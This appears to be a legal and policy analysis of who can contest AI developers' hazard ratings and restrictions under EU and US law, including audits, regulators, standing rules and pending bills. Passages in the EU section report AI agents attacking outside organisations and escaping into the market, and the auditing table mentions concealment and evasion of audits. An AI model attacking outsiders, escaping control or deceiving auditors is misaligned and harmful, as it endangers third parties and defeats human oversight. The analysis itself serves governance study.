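A filter can produce many false positives even when it works as intended, because some come from a safety margin that deliberately blocks harmless requests close to dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's account of the model's safeguards, it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and widened it further for Fable 5.1 because of that model's stronger cyber abilities. A challenger would have to show that a smaller margin would be safe enough. She would need to know how many harmful and harmless requests get through at different settings, which only the developer is likely to have tested.

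### Whether the restriction is proportionate

People who agree on all the technical evidence may still disagree about whether to lift a restriction. A simple calculation shows how much an argument like Anthropic's for its strict biology filters depends on the values one puts into it.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let H be the harm of wrongly lifting the restriction, and B the benefit that people lose if the developer wrongly keeps it. The expected cost of lifting the restriction is p × H. The expected cost of keeping it is (1 − p) × B, since people lose out needlessly only if the danger is not real. The developer should keep the restriction when lifting it has the higher expected cost:

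p × H > (1 − p) × B

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + H) > B. Dividing by B + H then gives the rule:

p > B / (B + H)

If the harm from lifting the restriction on a dangerous model is 20 times the benefit lost by restricting a safe one, the developer should keep the restriction when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the harm is only twice the lost benefit, the probability has to be above 1/3, or about 33%. A reviewer who studies all the tests and puts the probability at 15% should keep the restriction in the first case and lift it in the second, although the evidence about the model is the same in both.

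The rule also helps a reviewer decide how much proof to ask for. In ordinary civil cases, courts often ask whether a claim is more likely than not. Under that standard, a reviewer would lift any restriction on a model whose probability of danger is below 50%, which is correct only if H and B are equal. If H is 20 times B, a challenger who wants a restriction lifted has to bring the probability below about 5%, while a critic who wants one imposed only has to raise it above 5%. Over-restriction would then be much harder to prove than a dangerous lack of restriction, even though the reviewer applied the same rule to both complaints.

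One side also has to bear the burden of proof, which means it loses if the evidence is too thin to decide the dispute. This matters a lot when the evidence consists of ten attempts at an attack or nine successful novices. One reason to put the burden on the developer is that it holds most of the evidence and can most easily produce more. But if a mistake could kill thousands of people, it would be reckless to lift a restriction just because the developer's evidence was incomplete.

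Disputes over H and B are hard to settle because nobody can measure either well. H depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. The worst outcomes have few or no past cases to count. B includes drugs that nobody discovers and software flaws that nobody fixes. A biologist can describe her own lost work, but she can't easily estimate everyone else's. Some users would lose little because they could switch to another model.

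Some of the disagreement is also moral. The people who benefit from a release may not be the ones it endangers, and technical experts have no special authority to decide how much risk one group may impose on another. The developer also has a conflict of interest, since it earns money from a release while strangers would bear most of the harm.

A reviewer can still check whether a developer's reasoning is consistent. If a company keeps a model restricted while estimating a 10% chance that it is dangerous, the rule implies that the company considers H at least nine times as large as B. The reviewer could ask why, and whether the company made the same assumption about its other models. She could also ask whether a narrower restriction would be enough. The calculation treats the choice as all or nothing, but a trusted access programme might restore much of B while adding little risk. The answer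 can also change over time, because H falls as defenders fix the flaws that a model could exploit.

### What reviewers need to see

Outsiders can't answer most of these questions with public information. To dispute a capability finding properly, they need the model, a version without safeguards, and logs of the prompts, tools and failed attempts behind each score. They may also need dangerous details, such as an unfixed software flaw or a model's instructions for handling a pathogen. Giving all this to every challenger could cause the harm the restriction is meant to prevent.

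*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent specialists examine confidential evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. It describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the reviewers see and how far they have to trust the company, and gives loose estimates of the costs.

| Assurance | Time and cost | What reviewers can use | What they may miss |
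|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal information | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Models with all protections removed; samples of test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment |
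| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for leading AI systems and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered high assurance very difficult and very high assurance infeasible when they wrote.

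Settling a dispute over a classification would probably require at least moderate assurance. At limited assurance, reviewers take most of the company's statements at face value. At moderate assurance, they rerun some of its tests, can detect whether it reported only the favourable results, and see how it reached its decisions. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, reviewers with such access could have checked OpenAI's finding on autonomy. Anthropic's policy promises external reviewers fairly full information but requires external review only in narrow circumstances.

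Reviewers can examine confidential material without being able to take it away. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments, which would prevent leaks and stop the company from watching or influencing the tests. Reviewers could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices. A company could divide sensitive material between teams so that few people see all of it, or limit it to a "clean team" whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Confidentiality agreements, liability for leaks and professional penalties would give reviewers more reason to be careful.

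Some of this technology is still at an early stage. Anthropic and AISI have tested a system that lets each side keep its material private during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Office visits and confidentiality agreements need no new technology, and companies already use them when they show their financial records to auditors or potential buyers.

A company can also use secrecy as an excuse. If it refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the refusal against the company. Financial auditors have similar rules. An independent body would arbitrate disagreements, since a company may have a good reason to withhold something, such as a law that forbids disclosure. After the audit, the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, and the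 public would get a summary or redacted version.

These proposals would help a challenger only if someone commissioned an audit. A refused researcher could rarely afford even the cheapest level of audit, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules against shopping for a favourable auditor and want other ways of paying for audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a professional interest in the growth of auditing. The challenger would normally see only the public version of the report and would have to trust the auditors about the rest.

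## Can a European regulator or court review the decision?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand much of the evidence that a private auditor would have to negotiate for. Under the EU's AI Act, it can inspect a powerful model, order its developer to reduce the risks and, in extreme cases, take the model off the European market. Lawmakers designed these powers for models that are too dangerous, and the Act offers very little to someone who thinks a model is too tightly restricted.

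The Act's categories do not match the developers'. A "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" is one of the most capable models, and a "high-risk AI system" is a product for a sensitive use such as recruitment. A High or Critical rating from OpenAI does not put a model in either category, and a model that falls below every threshold in its developer's framework can still carry systemic risk under the Act.

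### Models with systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this category if technical evidence shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can change this threshold as technology improves.

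A developer can estimate the figure before training ends, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. The Act therefore lets the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, argue that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, and can send its arguments at the same time. The arguments should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If they don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the category.

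The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, for example because the provider failed to notify the Commission about it. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal, but only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence has to go to court instead, normally within two months, so it must decide whether to sue before it can request reassessment.

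Only the provider can use these procedures. Even if a user could use them and won, she would not gain access to a restricted model, because the category determines what the provider must do about risk and does not limit who may use the model.

### Products that a company says are not high-risk

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to letting an authority overturn a company's own hazard finding. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. Under Article 6, a company whose product has one of these uses can conclude that it isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that files job applications by date might qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks applicants would not.

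Under Article 80, a national authority with sufficient reason to think a company has wrongly classified its product as not high-risk must evaluate the classification itself (activeMind.legal, *Article 80*). If it finds that the product is high-risk, it must make the company comply with the rules for high-risk products. The authority applies the same legal conditions as the company did, so it can reject a wrong classification even if the company followed every step of the classification process.

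This power has little practical effect yet, because an authority that overturned a company's finding would have few duties to enforce. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* gives 2 August 2026 as the power's starting date, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law in force since 27 July delayed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

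Article 80 also does not help anyone who thinks a company has wrongly treated a product as high-risk. It would not have applied to the disputes over Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra either, because Annex III does not list the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

### What developers tell the regulator

A developer's internal classification reaches the Commission mainly through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

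Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory bringing a model with systemic risk to market must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and state what conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also document its tests and safeguards, provide available reports from independent evaluators, and describe how it decided to proceed. If it later has reason to think the justification no longer holds, it must update the report.

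This gives the AI Office much of what critics of GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, such as the evidence and reasoning behind a finding that a model is below a threshold. Outsiders get less, because signatories publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

### Who can ask for a review

The Act and the Commission's reporting tools offer four ways to bring a problem to an authority's attention.

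| Who | Route | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts | Qualified alert under Article 90 | A model that poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category | The Commission may investigate or designate the model |
| A company whose product contains another company's model | Complaint under Article 89 | The model provider's duties | The Commission must hear the company before closing any proceedings that its complaint started |
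| Any person or organisation | Complaint under Article 85 | AI systems | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| Someone professionally connected to a provider | Whistleblower tool | Violations and harmful practices | The AI Office can investigate and send follow-up questions |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that people need no specific interest or legal standing to complain under Article 85. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. So the Midas Project could use the tool to complain about ChatGPT as a product, but not to argue that OpenAI had underestimated the dangers of the model behind it.

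The companies that are allowed to complain about models have reasons not to. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that they must give their names and that the provider they accuse may later see the file. A start-up that depends on Claude may not want to accuse Anthropic of breaking the law. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, but they must have a professional connection to a provider.

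An independent researcher with evidence that a developer has under-classified a model would probably do best to approach the scientific panel. She can't issue an alert herself, and the panel doesn't have to act on what she sends. If the panel does issue an alert, the Commission still decides whether to use its powers.

### What the Commission can do

The European Commission can start with a formal request for information. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate the model, or have independent experts do so, if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. These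 powers give the Commission far more access than any developer has promised to an outside critic.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of these powers lets it change a rating made under a company's own framework. For example, if OpenAI rates a model High, the Commission could demand stronger safeguards, but OpenAI could keep the rating.

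The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears at first sight to show a breach of the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider also gets access to the file, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see confidential documents that its own staff cannot. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when the US government cut off access to Fable 5. Ordinary users in Europe don't have these rights either.

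So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

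The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents attacked outside organisations. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or fined any developer under its new powers.

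These inquiries concern incidents, but they could lead the Commission to review ratings. To decide whether a company assessed its risks properly, the Commission may have to examine what the company thought its model could do.

According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act contains no such rule and allows providers to sell models with systemic risk if they manage the risk. Her rule would also give developers a reason to rate their models as less dangerous.

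### Models in testing or withheld from Europe

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On either view, the Commission could normally do little about an under-classified model until it was on the market or had caused trouble. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, calls for Critical-level safeguards during development.

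The Act covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market as first making it available there by any means, including through an API. A limited release like Mythos Preview's would therefore probably count if even one European customer received the model.

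The Act may apply to a model even if the developer doesn't offer it to customers. The FAQ also includes models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act would plausibly apply, for example, if a developer sold no access to its strongest model but used it to check European users' conversations for misuse, although no court appears to have decided such a case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that an exception for purely internal uses doesn't extend to models with systemic risk.

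The Act normally doesn't apply if a developer keeps a model and every service that relies on it out of Europe. It also gives the Commission no power to make the developer offer the model to Europeans.

### Whether anyone can contest over-restriction

The AI Act does not forbid developers from restricting a model too much. Articles 53 to 55 require providers to document their models, respect copyright, manage systemic risk and report serious incidents, but they do not require providers to serve any particular customer. The Act also has no equivalent of the internal appeals that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to offer.

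A company that a developer has denied access to a model cannot use the complaint route in Article 89 either. That route is only for companies that have built a model into a product, which the rejected company has had no chance to do. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* also accepts complaints only about models on the EU market.

Companies that do have access could contest a hidden restriction, because providers must inform them of a model's capabilities and limitations. A company whose product got worse because a developer secretly weakened some answers could argue that the developer had broken this duty. Such a complaint about Fable 5's limit on AI development might have failed, because Anthropic had disclosed the limit in the system card. Even a successful complaint would only lead to better information and would not end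 the restriction.

Outside the Act, a challenger might be able to use EU competition law, which sometimes requires a dominant company to supply its rivals. The challenger would have to prove that the developer dominates a market and that its refusal to supply the model harms competition. The developer could then defend the restriction on safety grounds, and the court might have to consider how dangerous the model is.

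### Who can go to court

The EU's courts review the acts of EU institutions, so they cannot annul Anthropic's decision to refuse someone access to a model. That person could sue in a national court, but the AI Act gives them no enforceable right to the model. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that, according to the Commission, people can go directly to court to enforce the Act's new ban on AI systems that generate such images. That ban protects people from a harmful product, so it does not help someone who wants access to one.

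If the Commission itself designates or restricts a model, the provider can ask the General Court to annul the decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. On complex technical questions, the judges generally look for a clear error rather than repeat the whole assessment. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

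A user who loses access because of a Commission decision would struggle to bring the same case. Since the decision is addressed to the provider, she would have to show that it concerns her directly and individually. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German company that imported clementines challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the duty on them. The Court of Justice rejected the case as inadmissible because anyone could start importing clementines, so nothing distinguished the company from other importers. Anyone can likewise subscribe to an AI model, so even a company that had built its whole product on one would probably face the same objection, despite its much larger losses.

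A company that had complained under Article 89 would have a better argument. In competition cases, EU courts have allowed complainants to challenge the Commission's rejection of their complaints. The same might apply under the AI Act, because the company has a right to be heard before the Commission closes proceedings, but no court appears to have ruled on this. The right to be heard arises only once the Commission has opened proceedings.

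Other users might get a Commission order reviewed indirectly. If a user sued a developer for cutting off a service she had paid for, and the developer relied on the order in its defence, the national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the order was valid. If the developer had restricted the model on its own initiative, there would be no Commission order to review.

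## Can an American court or regulator review the decision?

An American court cannot set aside a developer's classification as arbitrary, because the law that allows such challenges, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, covers only federal agencies. Someone harmed by an agency's decision can ask a court to strike it down if the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible reason. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so the act doesn't require them to give reasoned decisions. Neither does the constitutional right to due process, which binds only the government.

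The government is sometimes involved in a company's decision. In June 2026, one developer limited the release of its next models at officials' request. A customer who was denied access might argue that the government had made the decision, but courts usually require proof that officials coerced the company. Even a direct government order can be hard to challenge. The Commerce Department used export-control powers against Fable 5, and Congress has exempted most decisions under those powers from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review.

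A challenger therefore has to show that the developer broke some other law, and in federal court she must first show that she has suffered the kind of injury required for standing to sue.

### Who has suffered an injury

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff has standing to sue only if she has a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a court could remedy. A researcher who lost a paid contract because a developer refused her access could probably meet this test. To win, she would also need to show that the company violated a legal right of hers, and no general American law gives her a right to use someone else's model. A competitor that lost sales would also have standing but would face the same problem.

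A member of the public who thinks a model is under-classified would usually lack standing to sue, because she could not show that she faced imminent harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance, because the harm they feared depended on a chain of guesses about what other people would do. Someone who fears a cyberattack would likewise have to guess that a criminal will get past the model's safeguards, attack successfully, and harm her in particular. The imminence requirement works badly for risks spread over a whole population. If a model gave each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 300, yet nobody could show that her own death was imminent.

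Under the reasoning of *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), an incorrect hazard rating also isn't a legal injury until it leads to some further harm. In that case, a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages over the flag, because the agency had not sent their files to any business.

State courts don't have to follow these federal rules, and a state legislature could let any resident sue a developer. But the states that have passed laws on advanced AI have mostly left enforcement to public officials.

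### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, how it tests for them, how it uses outside evaluators and who makes sure that staff follow the rules. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

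The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. Members of the public can report incidents too, but a wrong rating doesn't count as one, and the office doesn't have to review the public's reports.

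SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds. To win a case over under-classification, the state would have to show that the developer violated its own framework or made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements doesn't cover those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore honestly misjudge a model without breaking the law, and a vague framework gives it fewer specific commitments to violate. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had some chance under SB 53 because it accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required.

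The definition of catastrophic risk also limits the common defence that dangerous information is already available. It excludes such information only if people can get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the type of general-purpose AI model the law covers. Showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions would not be enough.

The most useful duty for someone who complains of over-restriction is a minor requirement that developers list any generally applicable restrictions on a model's use in the report they publish at release. A company that secretly blocked a whole type of work could break this rule. Fable 5's limit on AI development would probably have complied, because the law accepts disclosure in a system card.

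California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act covers developers who make models of the same size available in New York, and they too must publish a report at release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

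New York is stricter in some respects. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*, written before the amendment passed, lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and she can ask a court to order compliance. The National Law Review reported that the amendment would create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a power to make rules, which officials might use to demand more precise frameworks.

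Illinois legislators took a similar approach with SB 315. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, says Illinois, California and New York all make developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with private review of AI, but neither created a right to demand a new rating. In its original version, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. It would have given developers a reason to accept outside review by offering those with certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

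### Deception

Consumer law can apply to a developer that misleads people about a model's danger. The Federal Trade Commission can sue over a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Private citizens can't enforce that federal law, but many states have their own versions. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue if they lost money or property because of an unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practice.

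California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which may give paying customers a way to use SB 53. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let plaintiffs base a claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a breach of a federal banking law that they could not enforce directly. A customer who paid for a model could similarly argue that she lost money because its developer broke SB 53. No court appears to have decided whether such a claim is valid.

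Ratings are hard to challenge as deceptive because they are partly opinions. If a developer wrote that a model fell below a threshold while its own tests clearly showed the opposite, a plaintiff would have a strong case. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy would be harder to challenge, since the company admitted it was relying on indirect tests.

A customer who was turned away and believes that the developer exaggerated a danger for publicity usually has no money to recover, because she has paid nothing. Subscribers who received secretly weakened answers would have a better claim, because they paid for something they didn't get. A competitor can sue under the federal Lanham Act if it lost sales because of false advertising, for instance if a rival falsely claimed to have a safer model. In any of these cases, a court could order the company to correct its statements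 or pay compensation, but would have little reason to choose a new rating.

### Contract

A customer can sue if the developer breaks a contractual promise of access. Standard terms usually let AI companies suspend accounts and change their services, so ordinary subscribers have few promises to enforce. A large business may have negotiated a notice period or a guaranteed level of service. Courts normally award money for a broken contract and rarely force a company to keep serving a customer.

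Rejected applicants to a trusted access programme have no such contract, and neither do members of the public. A published safety framework is unlikely to create one, because the company offers it to nobody in particular and asks for nothing in return. A business customer could sue over under-classification if the developer had promised in the contract to test the model in a certain way.

### Refusal to deal

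American companies are generally free to choose their customers, even if they dominate a market. The Supreme Court recognised an exception in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with its only local rival and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full price, and seemed willing to lose money in the short term to hurt a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said that case was at or near the outer boundary of antitrust liability.

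An AI company challenging Fable 5's limits on AI development would have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. Its case would be stronger if Anthropic had previously sold it the same service and then given up profitable sales to weaken the company. Anthropic would reply that it set the limits for safety reasons.

This claim conflicts with the most common argument against a restriction, which is that other models can do much of the same work. If that is true of Mythos Preview, as its critics said, Anthropic probably has no monopoly. A challenger who proves that no other model has similar capabilities strengthens the case that Mythos Preview adds marginal risk.

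Competition law is stricter about agreements between rivals. If several developers agreed to refuse the same class of customers, a court would ask whether they were limiting competition, and a common safety standard might not excuse them. A successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses and ask the court to order the companies to stop. In one field, Congress has also created a right to obtain a restricted product, which the CREATES Act gives to makers of generic drugs.

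None of this helps with under-classification, since a developer that sells a dangerous model to everyone has refused nobody.

### Whistleblowers

Employees who know that a rating is wrong can take evidence to the authorities. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating.

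The court would have to decide only whether the company punished her unlawfully, not whether the model was over a threshold. Her report could still give the attorney general the internal test results that outsiders lack.

Contractors don't have this protection, because California's legislators removed them from the bill. This is a significant gap now that companies use outside evaluators. An assessor who works at OpenAI for another organisation may see the evidence behind a rating but have less protection than OpenAI's own employees. The law also does little for an employee who thinks a model is too tightly restricted, since excessive caution rarely endangers the public.

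### Free speech

If Congress gave researchers who were denied access a right to use a model, or required developers to explain their ratings, developers could argue that the government was forcing them to speak, which the First Amendment often forbids. No American court appears to have decided whether the government may order a company to release an AI model or to answer a type of request.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine the opposite case, in which the government blocks a release. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely mainly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over a licence to publish encryption software. A district court treated the software as speech, but the appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that machines run. The case isn't binding precedent,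 and they consider the status of software unsettled. They expect courts to allow a licensing system for models if it has proper procedural safeguards.

If weights are mainly functional, like the parts of an engine, an order to provide access looks more like ordinary economic regulation. But a developer could argue that it expresses its values when it chooses what its model will and won't say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Courts may not treat a chatbot's answers the same way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech.

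Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require businesses to give customers factual and uncontroversial information about their services. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the reporting requirement forced the companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

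A duty to publish how many attacks a model completed is close to the first case, because a test score is a fact. A duty to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable is closer to the second. The outcome would probably depend on whether judges see a hazard rating as technical information about a product, as they might see a fire rating, or as the company's view on a contested public question. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this for SB 53 or RAISE.

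### Licensed private verifiers

A draft bill in Congress would go further than the state laws by having outside verifiers judge whether a developer's protections are good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. Hadfield, who helped develop the idea behind the bill, wrote that if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release.

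The version introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a model. Attorneys general could still sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation and for court orders requiring compliance with the bill's transparency and verification rules.

Commerce would license independent verification organisations and check their independence from the AI industry. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would see unredacted records, interview staff and report at least every six months. It would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. SB 53 leaves that judgment entirely to the company.

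If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The bill sets out this procedure:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must share the evidence and bears the burden of proof.
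3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and can renew it after making a new finding.
4. The federal district court in Washington can set a final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But courts could hear only constitutional claims while an order was provisional. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before any court examined the evidence. Officials might also avoid the procedure by citing a less severe danger.

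Only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. The bill does not specify who can sue over a final order, so a customer that lost its product might try to sue. Nobody could use the bill to challenge a restriction that the developer chose itself.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. He also warns that verifiers could fail to scrutinise the developers who pay them, and that the Secretary's role exposes the decision to politics. The bill addresses the risk of lax verification by requiring Commerce to revoke the licence of a verifier that approves inadequate protections. But it also shields licensed verifiers, even careless ones, from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

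Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticised a federal proposal by OpenAI because it would let the developer decide what to redact from its public reports, with nobody to rule on disputed redactions. Under the FRONTIER Act, only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could request a ruling on redactions in verifiers' reports, which a Commerce official would issue within 30 days of the request.

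The bill would replace state rules on AI transparency, audits and incident reports, probably including most of SB 53 and RAISE. It would leave general consumer and contract law in place. Three members of each party sponsored it, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

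### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises instead. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies promise to maintain internal safety controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

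An auditor working under the accord might find that a rating is wrong. If the company ignored the finding, no one, including the government, could use the accord to make it act. The company could still break consumer law by falsely claiming in public to follow the accord.

### Which error each route can reach

| Route | Who can use it | Over-restriction | Under-classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier-AI laws | Attorneys general | General restrictions that the developer did not disclose | Broken frameworks and misleading statements, but not honest mistakes |
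| Deception law | Regulators, customers who lost money, some competitors | False claims of danger; hidden limits on a paid service | False claims of safety |
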